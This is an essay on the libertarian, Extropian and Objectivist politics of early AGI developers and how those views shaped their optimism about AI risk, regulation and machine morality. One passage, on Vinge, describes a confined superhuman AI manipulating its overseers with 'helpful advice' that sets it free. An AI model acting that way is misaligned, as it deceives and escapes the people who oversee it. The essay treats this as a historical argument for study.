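# Objectivist, Extropian and libertarian ideas among early AGI developers, and their attitudes to risk

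## Who were the early AGI developers, and what did Objectivists, libertarians and Extropians believe?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and do any intellectual task that a person can. Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss brought the term into use in the early 2000s, when most artificial intelligence researchers worked on narrower problems such as chess or speech recognition. Those who wanted to build a general machine, or worried about what it might do, were a small community. Many of them had met through the Extropians, a group centred in California who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. Most Extropians wanted to shrink or abolish the state, and some also admired the novelist Ayn Rand and her philosophy, Objectivism.

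Three attitudes in this circle need explaining. The first is optimism that very powerful machines would turn out well for people. The second is opposition to using law to slow, license or inspect AI research. The third is a set of ideas about whether safety would come from the goals that programmers gave a machine, from the machine's own rationality, or from many machines keeping one another in check. Libertarian premises could plausibly produce all three, but so could youth, an engineer's temperament, or living in California during the internet boom, which makes it hard to tell how much the politics contributed.

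### Libertarians, anarcho-capitalists and Objectivists

Libertarians hold that people may use force only against those who start it. They count robbery and assault as starting it, and usually much of what governments do as well. In their view, a tax is money taken under threat, and a licensing law threatens people who have harmed nobody. They conclude that the state should be small or absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats libertarianism as a family of views with a left branch, some of whose members would make anyone who claims land or minerals compensate everyone else. The Extropians belonged to the free-market branch, whose main dispute was whether to keep any state at all.

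Libertarians who would keep a state want a minimal one, limited to little more than police, courts and an army. Anarcho-capitalists would leave even these to the market. In David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, people buy protection from competing firms, and when customers of different firms have a dispute, the firms take it to a private arbitrator because fighting is expensive. Anarcho-capitalists also argue that even a minimal state violates the libertarian rule against starting force, because it forbids rival firms to sell protection on its territory even if they have attacked nobody. Defenders of the minimal state answer that rights need one final authority to interpret them, and that without it the strongest firm would decide.

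Rand (1905–1982), who emigrated from Russia to the United States at 21, firmly supported a minimal state. Her politics rested on a broader philosophy, Objectivism. She held that reality doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, that reason is the only means of knowing it, and that a rational person's proper aim is his own life and happiness. She derived rights from these ideas, because someone who has to live by his own judgment needs other people to leave him free to act on it, and force prevents him from doing so. Government exists to protect those rights, and holds a monopoly on retaliatory force for that purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand*, this defence of the minimal state greatly inspired the libertarian movement, but Rand largely disowned the movement.

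Rand herself was harsher, dismissing them as "hippies of the right" in a passage from her periodical *The Objectivist*, which the Ayn Rand Lexicon reprints under *Libertarians*. She wrote that anyone who claimed to combine her philosophy with anarchism understood neither. She objected to their premises as much as to their conclusions. A later Objectivist passage in the same lexicon accuses libertarians of plagiarising Rand's rule against starting force and then treating it as an absolute without a philosophical foundation. An Objectivist and an anarcho-capitalist might therefore oppose the same law on AI research and still regard each other as enemies. They might also expect different things of a machine, since only the Objectivist's philosophy commits him to the view that morality follows from reason.

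### What made an Extropian

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, as Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Transhumanism implies no particular politics, but Extropianism was its libertarian form. The name was invented as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics.

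Max More, a British philosopher, wrote the Extropian movement's creed, *The Extropian Principles*, and kept revising it. The version of January 1996 lists five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Its politics is mostly in the last of these. Spontaneous order is order that arises from many people's separate choices without a central plan, as the economist Friedrich Hayek described markets. A price reflects what many buyers and sellers know, and no planning office could gather all that knowledge. More (1996) found the same pattern in evolution, ecosystems and brains, and wrote that Extropians had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control". He rejected coercion even when it was meant to protect the person coerced. He was more guarded about technology than the movement's reputation would suggest, and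 favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", so long as the caution did not stifle progress.

Rand was one of several influences on Extropianism. More's ten recommended introductory books include her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, but also Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which defends the kind of anarchism that Rand despised. More warned readers that listing a book did not mean he fully agreed with it. Extropianism and Objectivism also differ about certainty. At the first Extropian conference, More gave a talk on "pancritical rationalism", the doctrine that a rational person holds every belief open to criticism, including the belief in rationality. Rand built her philosophy on axioms that she thought nobody could coherently deny.

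The Extropians' position on whether they had to be libertarians changed during the 1990s. The mailing list's welcome message of December 1993 put libertarian politics first among its readers' shared interests. *Are Extropians Libertarian?* (Newstrom, 2000) reproduced that message and a recollection by Perry Metzger, who had set up the list. Metzger wrote that the group differed from other transhumanists because "we were all libertarians". More had changed the official position by 1999, when he told the list in *Extropians and political views* that Extropianism did not require anybody to be a libertarian or to hold particular beliefs about government.

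The creed had also changed. Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) replaced spontaneous order with "open society". More kept his complaint about experts but added one word, so that he now rejected *coercive* central control. He described law and government as means to happiness and progress, and favoured whichever laws best kept a society open. An Extropian could have used the 1998 text to argue for a compulsory AI safety law, despite the document's general leaning against such measures, but could hardly have done so with the 1996 text.

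The members' politics changed less than the text did. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes 2002) reports a poll of list participants from February and March 2002 in which 56% called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and a further 15% chose other positions, generally in favour of a minimal state. Libertarianism was thus still the usual view on the list well after More had made it optional. But a sizeable minority held other views, so membership of the list is poor evidence of any one person's politics.

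### From a magazine to the Singularity Institute

More was born Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and went to the University of Southern California for his doctorate. He and Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow and had coined the word "extropy", published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in August or September 1988. The issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), and the magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997. Hughes notes that the first issue listed libertarian politics among the magazine's topics, and that in 1991 Bell contributed an essay on Friedman's idea of privately produced law.

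The mailing list also began in 1991. Bostrom thinks it was perhaps the most important thing the Extropians produced, because it brought together people who had been working separately on life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), space travel and computing. More and Bell's nonprofit, the Extropy Institute, held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in spring 1994. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote that year, and Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of academic AI, gave it in 1995. The programmes in the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* show AI taking up more of the conferences as the decade went on. In 1997 Minsky, Voss and the economist Robin Hanson sat on a panel about the arrival of AI, subtitled "Continuity or Singularity?"

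The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible for humans to predict. The idea builds on an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote the influential version of the idea in 1993, predicting that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

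Extropians also used the word more loosely, for a general acceleration of history. Robert Munafo's *Extropianism*, a web page he began in the 1990s, gives one calculation behind this usage. World population up to 1998 roughly fitted the formula C / (K − year), with C about 200 billion and K equal to 2027, so the formula gives a population that goes to infinity as 2027 approaches. Munafo took the agreement between this and several other extrapolations as a sign that some sudden transformation lay about thirty years ahead. In 2014 he added that the extrapolations now pointed to about 2044, again thirty years ahead. A forecast that stays thirty years ahead as time passes is weak support for any date, but the argument from self-improving machines does not depend on it.

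That argument leaves open how fast this would happen. In a hard takeoff, AI would improve itself from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or less. A slow takeoff would take years or decades, leaving time for testing, for competitors to catch up and for legislatures to act. Much of the later dispute over regulation depended on which kind of takeoff people expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who joined the Extropians as a teenager, wanted to bring about the Singularity deliberately. He proposed a "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could rewrite its own code to make itself steadily smarter. Goertzel records that discussions on Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian" mailing list led to the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).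 Around 2001 he named its aim "Friendly AI", meaning an AI built to want to act benevolently and to keep wanting to. Ensuring that it keeps wanting to is harder, because a machine that rewrites its own code might also rewrite its goals.

The new institute developed among people connected to the old one. It helped to sponsor the fifth Extropian conference, in San Jose in June 2001, where Yudkowsky spoke on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". In their introduction to the conference, the organisers conceded that AI and other new technologies were dangerous. But they attacked "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up developing certain technologies, and described the event as part of a "cultural counter-offensive".

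Argument about Friendly AI then moved largely to SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list, named for "shock level four", his label for the most extreme ideas about the future. Goertzel ran a separate AGI list, where people who were building systems compared designs. On 3 May 2006 the Extropy Institute's president, Natasha Vita-More (2006), said in *ANNOUNCE* that the institute would close. The board deemed its mission "essentially completed", according to the institute's *Next Steps* (2006). A libertarian blogger, in History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), still mourned it as a "unique" libertarian organisation, although it had been officially neutral for seven years.

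### Builders and writers

Voss, Goertzel and Legg are the recurring figures in this history who worked directly on systems they hoped would lead to general intelligence. Voss, a German-born engineer, made his money in business software in South Africa before he moved to the United States in 1995. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Peter Voss* lists four AI companies he founded afterwards, including one that automated call centres and one that makes a conversational assistant called Aigo. It describes him as "mainly sympathetic to the philosophy of Objectivism" and says Extropianism is the philosophy that best embodies his interest in overcoming human limits. He is therefore the clearest case of an AGI developer with ties to both philosophies.

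Goertzel, a mathematician by training, started a series of AGI projects from the late 1990s onwards. He had traded ideas with a few Extropian thinkers, though he knew only one well, the computer scientist Sasha Chislenko. He shared their technological hopes but opposed their politics in print. Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, worked for both Goertzel and Voss and in 2010 co-founded the AI company DeepMind. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), a summary of a memoir by a colleague at Voss's company, mentions Legg's time there but gives no evidence of his views on the state.

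Moravec built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and in *Mind Children* he forecast that robots would succeed humanity. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written software for displaying scientific data, wrote about AGI and wanted government to regulate it. Yudkowsky set out to build an AGI and founded an organisation to do it, but he mainly produced theory and argument. Goertzel reported in 2000 that Yudkowsky held a libertarian philosophy, which Yudkowsky traced partly to his own childhood, when well-meaning adults had done harm by trying to direct him.

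The others mostly wrote. More was a philosopher and organiser, and Bell became a law professor. Hanson had been an AI researcher before he turned to economics, and he was known on the list for "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed questions. Eric Drexler made molecular nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), and co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for it. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in the late 1990s for transhumanists of any politics. Any correlation between ideology and attitudes to risk has to be drawn from a group of about this size, including no more than five builders.

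### What survives, and how it misleads

The mailing lists are the richest evidence, better than any memoir, because the messages are dated and in the writers' own names. The original Extropians archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people, and the successor list brings the total to about 256,000. But the original archive seems to start only in July 1996, when More told subscribers that posts were "now appearing" on it after a change of server. The list's first five years, when by Metzger's account everyone was a libertarian, are probably missing. About a year and a half is also missing in the early 2000s, between the end of the old archive and the start of the new one.

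The most frequent posters also take up the most space on the lists, and the people who stayed to post were not a random sample of those who had tried them. Goertzel once suggested there that compassion might be an ethical universal, got some flames and "Ayn Rand-ish refutations", and left when his free 30 days ended because the list charged an annual fee after that. Hughes mentions women who quit over its aggressive style of argument. More than 80% of the respondents in the 2002 poll were male, and more than half were under 30. A poll of people who remained and chose to answer will tend to overstate how far everyone who passed through the list agreed.

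Hughes and Bostrom both had a stake in the movement whose history they wrote. Bostrom had helped to found the World Transhumanist Association, and Hughes was its secretary when he wrote his history. Hughes also urged transhumanists to put some distance between themselves and their "anarcho-capitalist roots". Both date the Extropy Institute to 1992, but its own closing letter gives 1990. Hughes dates version 3.0 of the *Principles* to 2000, though the document carries a 1998 copyright. He also writes that Drexler addressed the 1994 conference, but the institute's programme does not list him that year; it lists him as keynote speaker in 1997. Each slip is minor, but together they are a reason to prefer a dated document to a later account wherever both exist.

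Recollections recorded after AI became important need even more care. The memoir behind *The Future Is Extropian* traces Bitcoin, AGI research and the study of existential risk to the Extropian list, which the memoir's author administered in 1996. The summary raises the question of how much of this is accurate history and how much was selected to fit the author's story. Someone recalling the 1990s in 2025 knows which of the list's members became famous and can easily forget the rest.

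## Why did Extropians expect advanced technology to turn out well?

More first published the Extropian Principles in 1990, according to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, and was still revising them in 2003. He never set out his optimism as a formal argument, but across the versions it comes to four claims:

1. Scarcity, disease and even ageing are problems that intelligence can solve, and technology increases the intelligence available.
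2. People who are free to try many approaches find solutions faster than a central authority would.
3. Past warnings of catastrophe were wrong because the forecasters overlooked human inventiveness.
4. The future depends on what people do, and people who expect to succeed do more.

If all four are true, the future will probably be good as long as nobody stops people from building it. The argument is about technology in general. In the 1996 text, More named artificial intelligence in a long list, alongside virtual reality and off-planet migration, and did not discuss it separately.

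### Optimism as a rule for action

In 1996 More called the fourth claim "dynamic optimism". It was partly a forecast that "many ancient human ailments" would be cured, but only if people took charge and produced the cures. He contrasted this with faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials would solve everything, which he thought made people passive. While drafting the 1998 version, More (1998) told the mailing list that he did not mean a "sit-back-and-wait kind of optimism". A list member complained that he constantly had to explain the word "dynamic", and More changed it to "practical". Two years later, More (2000) was still explaining that the emphasis was on doing things rather than hoping for them.

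A rule like this can help even people who forecast poorly, because many projects fail for lack of effort. It is less useful for judging whether a project is safe. In 1996, More wrote that Extropians should acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking. An engineer who applied that advice to a warning about her own machine might discount the warning before checking it. In 1998, More partly guarded against this by describing practical optimism as "critical optimism" and asking Extropians to avoid both complacency and recklessness.

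### From markets to open societies

In 1996 More based the second claim on spontaneous order, mainly on Hayek's argument about prices. When he turned to "open society" in 1998, he emphasised criticism instead as a reason to trust free people. He argued that people in an open society can point out mistakes and try something else, so it is more dangerous to suppress bad ideas by force than to let people hold them. He called this method of running many experiments at once "social parallel processing". The same revision removed some political language elsewhere. More had been considering a principle called "Self-Ownership", but he agreed with a critic on the list that ownership is primarily a political concept, and he used "Self-Direction" in the final text.

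Both versions depend on trial and error. A company that sells a bad product goes bankrupt, and its rivals learn from the failure. A town that adopts a bad policy can look at its neighbours and change course. Trial and error works only if somebody survives the mistake and can learn from it. Max More came close to this point in 1998, when he wrote that Extropians were "radical in intent but cautious in approach" because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He was writing about social reform and did not extend the reasoning to releasing an AGI into the world economy, where it would also apply.

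### The record of failed warnings

In 1996 More accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of making irresponsible predictions of doom. His reading list included *The Ultimate Resource* by the economist Julian Simon, who argued that a larger population solves more problems because it contains more inventive people. Munafo's *Extropianism* presents the whole movement as a response to such predictions. His examples include Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1980s. Instead, wheat became cheaper over two centuries, and by 1997 the main food problem in the United States was obesity. Munafo thought these forecasters were all wrong because they left out technological progress. The economist Bryan Caplan went further in a 2007 Econlib post, which defended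 "blanket skepticism" about supposedly impending disasters and recommended an essay of More's.

One of Munafo's examples only partly supports the Extropian conclusion. Forecasters had expected American air pollution to keep getting worse, but it improved, and he credits regulation in the early 1970s as well as new technology. People disliked the pollution and acted against it. A warning that persuades people to prevent a disaster will look like a false alarm afterwards, so some failed predictions may be evidence that warnings are useful.

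The record is also a poor guide to extinction. Anyone who reviews past predictions of human extinction will find that they were all false, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to review them. They would find this whether the danger had been tiny or people had survived a large one by luck. Malthus's prediction of famine was different, because survivors could have confirmed it.

### The Proactionary Principle

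In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online conference, the Vital Progress Summit, to defend research on human enhancement. Its discussions led to the "proactionary principle", an alternative to the "precautionary principle", which several environmental treaties had adopted. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More quoted a strong version of the precautionary principle from the Wingspread Declaration. Under that version, when an activity threatens health or the environment, the authorities should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity must bear the burden of proof.

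More objected that people who apply this rule imagine the worst that could happen if they act, and assume nothing terrible will happen if they don't. They overlook existing dangers, such as infection and hunger, and treat restrictions as harmless, although restrictions make people poorer and poorer people have worse health. He thought if earlier generations had applied the rule widely, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

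More's criticism fits the Wingspread Statement better than it fits the 1992 Rio Declaration, which he also quoted. The Rio Declaration covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against them. A government that follows it has to consider what its precautions cost, which is much of what More wanted. He still rejected every version of the precautionary principle as biased against progress.

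Under More's proactionary principle, anyone who proposes a restriction has to justify it. Decision-makers should count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and judge natural and man-made risks by the same standard. They should consider restrictions only when the possible harm is severe and reasonably probable, and should keep them proportionate. Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), added procedures such as choosing disinterested experts, appointing a devil's advocate and setting a date to revisit the decision. In a journal article, More wrote that regulatory agencies, "if involved", should use his principle, and he did not demand that governments abolish them.

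Max More called it illegitimate to make innovators prove that their products are safe, but he placed the burden of proof on people who wanted to restrict those products. Either choice favours one side when the evidence is inconclusive. There is very little evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet, so the choice may settle the whole question.

### A drug that arrives two years late

A made-up case shows how the two principles differ. Suppose a company has a heart drug that would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 30,000 users a year. Two more years of trials would reveal the defect, and so would two years of ordinary use.

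A regulator who follows the Wingspread version waits for the company to prove that the drug is safe. If she approved the drug and it turned out to be defective, 60,000 people would die, their families would know the cause, and newspapers would name the official responsible. If she waits, heart disease kills 20,000 people whom the drug would have saved, but nobody can identify them or trace their deaths to her decision. Economists often call the first kind of harm visible and the second invisible.

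A regulator who follows More counts both the lives that approval would save and the lives it might take. Approval would save 20,000 people over the two years, and a 10% chance of a defect that kills 60,000 means 6,000 expected deaths, so she approves the drug, perhaps with close monitoring. If the chance of a defect were above one in three, expected deaths would exceed 20,000 and she would delay approval. More's method can therefore favour delay, and a regulator following Rio could do the same calculation.

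Other writers applied the idea of invisible harm to technology as a whole, not just to drugs. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, wrote in The Technium that leaving things as they are has hidden penalties that may become visible only over time. The life-extension site Fight Aging! warned in its post *The Proactionary Principle* that relinquishment would lead to "millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging".

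### Bill Joy and harms that nobody survives

Joy, the chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued for relinquishment in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. He thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because a small group could use them to cause a disaster that kept spreading. A bomb needs rare materials and large installations and explodes once, whereas the new technologies might need only knowledge, and their products might copy themselves.

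More replied within weeks. Nanotech Now's *Misc Papers* lists his essay as "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, The Future", dated 7 May 2000. Extropians mainly objected that Joy's proposal would lead to deaths, a point Fight Aging! later emphasised, and that a ban would fail because somebody would break it.

The deaths that delay would allow are a serious objection to it even when the danger is extinction. About 150,000 people die every day, according to Munafo, or roughly 55 million a year. If advanced technology would end all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, an assumption very generous to the Extropians, a year's delay would mean 55 million more deaths. The world had about 6.5 billion people in 2005, so an extra 1 percentage point in the chance of extinction would mean 65 million expected deaths. On these figures, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered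 the chance of extinction by more than about 0.85 percentage points, even without counting future generations. A smaller reduction would favor the Extropians' position. The dispute therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it, and More does not answer either question in his general case for technology.

The Proactionary Principle also gives no consistent answer about extinction. Several of its rules count against worrying about AI, because they put known threats ahead of hypothetical ones, immediate threats ahead of distant ones, and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. But other rules give priority to human life and to irreversible harms, and discount a harm only as far as people could adapt to it, which they couldn't do with extinction. More also asked for the measure with the highest "expectation value", which normally means multiplying the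 size of a harm by its probability. By that method a 1% risk to everyone outweighs the certain death of a million people, but always putting known threats first gives the opposite result, and More did not say which should prevail.

Some of his remedies would also fail in the case of human extinction. He preferred the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause, but nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. He also recommended learning by acting, which works only if people survive to learn from the results.

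He still had one good reply to Joy. A society that gave up powerful technologies would be less able to stop natural dangers that might also threaten everyone, such as a new disease or an asteroid. This is a reason to compare technologies one by one, and that comparison could easily favour rushing a vaccine while delaying an AGI.

### Vinge's argument that nobody can stop

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the standard argument that a ban on superhuman machines would fail. Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the next advance leaves that advantage to a country that doesn't. Vinge wrote that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government was in "deadly fear" of them, provided such machines were possible at all. He thought they probably were, but allowed that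 the human brain might be so much more powerful than any computer that the Singularity would never come.

A libertarian could reasonably take this as support for leaving AI alone, since a law that cannot work does harm without any benefit. But Vinge also used competition to argue against safety measures. Drexler had suggested confining a superhuman machine and examining its results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He also thought that any rules built into a machine's mind that were strict enough to work would make it less capable, so competitors would build unrestricted machines.

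He thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He believed people could still influence how the Singularity began, much as a small push can change the direction of an avalanche, though they might not know which push was right. He had hoped that improving human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, but concluded that he couldn't promise this, because evolution has left people with a deadly attitude to competition.

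More expected competition to lead to the solutions that people want, while Vinge expected it to lead to whatever wins, even if everyone would prefer something else. Vinge's premises lead as easily to fatalism as to optimism. Rejecting relinquishment did not require optimism either, since Yudkowsky rejected it while taking the danger from AI seriously.

Vinge's argument shows why one country would gain little by stopping alone, but it doesn't rule out a ban that all governments wanted and could enforce on one another, because no rival would then get ahead. Vinge gave no reason why they couldn't enforce it. He could have said that computers are cheap, common and easy to hide, though how much this would hinder enforcement might depend on the kind of AI. Even a ban that some developers evaded might still allow some more years for safety research.

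### Moravec's indifference

Another reason some people were calm about AI was that they accepted that humanity might not survive it. In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec how his robots would affect society and the economy. Moravec replied, in an exchange Goertzel quotes, that the question was largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and that what mattered in the long run was what remained. He asked whether it matters to us now that the dinosaurs are extinct. Dery objected that he would not equate failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society, and Moravec answered that he would.

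Goertzel, a critic of Extropian politics, presented the exchange as extreme anti-socialism. But nothing he quotes from it is about property, taxes or the state, and a socialist who cared only about the long course of evolution could have said the same. Goertzel also conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, so the interview is weak evidence of what Moravec firmly believed.

More also regarded humanity as a passing stage, but he expected living people to improve themselves and eventually merge with their machines, so that they would benefit themselves. Goertzel noticed the conflict between Moravec's detachment and More's promise that the superior beings of the future would be benevolent, and considered it the central weakness of Extropianism. This conflict also makes it harder to rank these people by their optimism. Moravec and More could both say that the future would go well, but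 if robots replaced humanity entirely, More would have lost what he hoped for, while Moravec, judging by what he told Dery, would not.

### The forecasts of 1995

Dated forecasts show more exactly how optimistic Extropians were. In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and machines that would eat asteroids and reproduce. Maxwell Tabarrok revisited their answers in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023). Drexler's answers have fared worst of the seven. He expected complete molecular assemblers (machines that build things atom by atom), revived cryonics patients, uploaded human minds and a substantial share of the economy away from Earth by 2026. None of these had happened by the beginning of December 2026.

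Not every Extropian made forecasts like these. The programmer Hal Finney (1999) told the list that fusion, AI and space colonies had all been twenty years away since the 1950s. He expected nanotechnology to stay twenty years away, though a forecasting game at the time pointed to the early 2020s, and he thought AI would remain a distant prospect too. He was right about nanotechnology and much too pessimistic about AI. In 2001 Greg Burch, the Extropy Institute's vice president, checked predictions he had made three years earlier for 2000–2015 and found that he had been too optimistic about space and a little too cautious about computers. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson 1998) quotes a message in which More himself declined to say when a breakthrough in life extension would come, because nobody could predict the timing of the discoveries it depended on.

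Drexler's dates are evidence against the first Extropian claim, at least in the strong form that hard problems are solved quickly once enough intelligent people work on them. The dates don't show that he thought the technologies were safe, and Vinge's 1993 paper credits him with the warning that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Drexler expected more by 2026 than the other forecasters did, but he had also thought about how it could go wrong, and anyone who believed his dates would have expected less time to prepare.

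## Would a more rational machine be a more moral one?

Anyone who expected a smarter-than-human machine to also be more moral than humans had little reason to worry about how much time was left to prepare. Peter Voss has defended this expectation for years. He treats ethics as a science and thinks a machine that reasons better than people will reach the right moral conclusions sooner than they did. The conclusions he has in mind are largely Ayn Rand's, so his case depends on whether her ethics follows from reason alone and whether it would apply to a machine.

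### Rand's argument, step by step

Rand (1964), in *The Objectivist Ethics*, printed a lecture she had given at the University of Wisconsin in February 1961. She began by asking why anyone needs values. Her answer has five steps:

1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep. Only a being that faces an alternative, and acts to bring about one outcome and not the other, can have values.
2. The most basic alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never disappears, whereas an organism that stops doing what its nature requires will die. An organism's own life is therefore its ultimate value, by which it should judge everything else.
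3. Plants and animals pursue what they need automatically, but people have to work out how to grow food or build a shelter, and they can choose not to think. Reason is therefore the human means of survival, and rationality is the basic virtue.
4. Each person should live for his own sake, by thinking and productive work. He should sacrifice neither himself to others nor others to himself.
5. Other people are valuable to him as sources of knowledge and as partners in trade. Robbers and dictators live off those who produce, and in the end they destroy themselves along with their victims. Nobody may start the use of force.

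The second step has a gap, because even if only living things can have values, they might ultimately value something other than life. Nobody can recover from an illness without first being ill, but that doesn't make illness good. The philosopher Robert Nozick, himself a defender of the minimal state, made a similar objection in 1971.

The fourth step has a different problem. A tyrant who dies old and rich has survived very well, so Rand needed a reason to say that he failed. She replied that the standard is "man's survival qua man", meaning the life of a rational being over a whole lifetime, not merely staying alive. This excludes the tyrant only because Rand had already decided that his way of living was less than human. The standard also depends on human nature, so a being with a different nature might reason just as carefully and arrive at different rules.

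The fifth step works only if rational people's interests are compatible, since otherwise one might sometimes gain by robbing another. Rand defended this in her 1962 essay *The “Conflicts” of Men’s Interests* with the case of two men who apply for the same job. She thought the loser's interests did not suffer, for four reasons. Wanting the job does not prove that he deserves it or that losing it harms him (reality). A firm that could only ever find one applicant would have to close, so over a lifetime both men benefit from the competition (context). Neither is entitled to want a job while refusing to think about what makes jobs possible (responsibility). If the employer chose rationally, the winner earned the job and took nothing that belonged to the loser (effort).

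The point about context is the most persuasive of these. A worker in a growing economy can lose one job and still be better off than he would be in a society without competition, because he can find another. Rand assumed that he could, writing that a rational man "may need a job, but not any one particular job". She also limited the whole claim to rational people in a free society, who can avoid dealing with the irrational. Neither the assumption nor the limit is likely to hold if one party is an AGI.

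### The robot that can have no values

To support her first two steps, Rand asked her audience to imagine "an immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. She concluded that it would have nothing to gain or lose, and so could have no interests or goals.

Rand's example proves less than it seems to, because her robot is not only immortal but also unable to change in any respect. It cannot learn anything, or even remember that it has just won a game of chess, so it is easy to believe that it has no values. But suppose the robot is merely indestructible, and can still perceive, plan and fail. If it tried to build a bridge, the bridge might fall down. Success and failure would then be real alternatives for the robot, even though its survival was never in doubt.

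An article published by IEET, a transhumanist think tank, similarly argues that an indestructible robot with human abilities would still have values and motivation. Rand's example was awkward for transhumanists who admired her, because they hoped to abolish ageing, and if values depended on mortality, doing so would remove their own reasons to live. The article also points out that people who lived indefinitely would not be indestructible.

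An AGI could lose its power supply, or its owners could delete it, so Rand's indestructible robot is a poor model of one. An Objectivist has to ask whether an AGI would be alive. Rand described life as "self-sustaining and self-generated action". A program on a rented server hardly qualifies, because technicians keep it going. A machine that ran its own power station and made its own spare parts would come much closer. Rand wrote only of organisms, but her description doesn't clearly exclude such a machine.

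An Objectivist who thinks machines cannot be alive should conclude that they have no values and will remain tools, so any danger comes from the people who use them. The host of the Troubadour Podcast, who ranks Rand with Melville and Dostoevsky, expresses roughly this view in a 2024 interview, *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss*. He expects AI to be only a tool, but his reasons are not Rand's. He argues that understanding human life takes a body and the experience of pain, and he doubts that a machine without them could judge when a revolution is worth dying for. He compares AI to dentures, which are good but not quite as good as teeth, and says he fears none of it.

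Calling a very capable machine a tool does little to show that it is safe. IBM's Deep Blue had no stake in winning at chess, yet it beat the world champion. In a footnote, Rand explained that she called automatic functions such as the circulation of the blood "goal-directed" because of the result they produce, without implying that they have a purpose. She applied the term only to organisms, but a machine could be goal-directed in the same sense. If it reliably brought about some result and got around whatever stood in its way, including people, it would be dangerous even if it valued nothing.

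### Objectivism without Rand

Voss drew the opposite conclusion. He told the podcast's host that an AGI would come up with "very much objectivist principles" and would do so "without Ayn Rand". The host had asked how a machine could write something like the Declaration of Independence if it did not love freedom. Voss answered that love was unnecessary, because if the purpose of ethics is human flourishing, and people need freedom to flourish, a machine can deduce that people should be free.

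The host objected that somebody first had to discover this, and that it took thousands of years. He did not blame Aristotle for failing to free slaves. Voss conceded that an AGI would not be omniscient and that people learn partly from experience. He said communism had once sounded reasonable to him too, until he saw how the experiment turned out. But he thought a more rational being would have learned such lessons much sooner than people did, because people find it uncomfortable to change their minds and some of them profited from slavery.

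The remark about profit suggests the best argument for Voss's position. Many moral errors come from self-interest rather than a lack of intelligence in the ordinary sense. People reason worse about their own conduct than about other people's, which is why judges do not try their own cases. A machine with nothing to gain from slavery might have condemned it earlier than slave owners did. Voss wants to design AGI without such distortions. He separates what he calls cognitive emotions, such as surprise and confusion, from those that serve survival and reproduction, such as jealousy, hatred and love. A thinking machine needs the first kind, but he would leave out the second. The machine would still recognise both kinds in people, just as a psychologist can recognise a patient's distress without sharing it.

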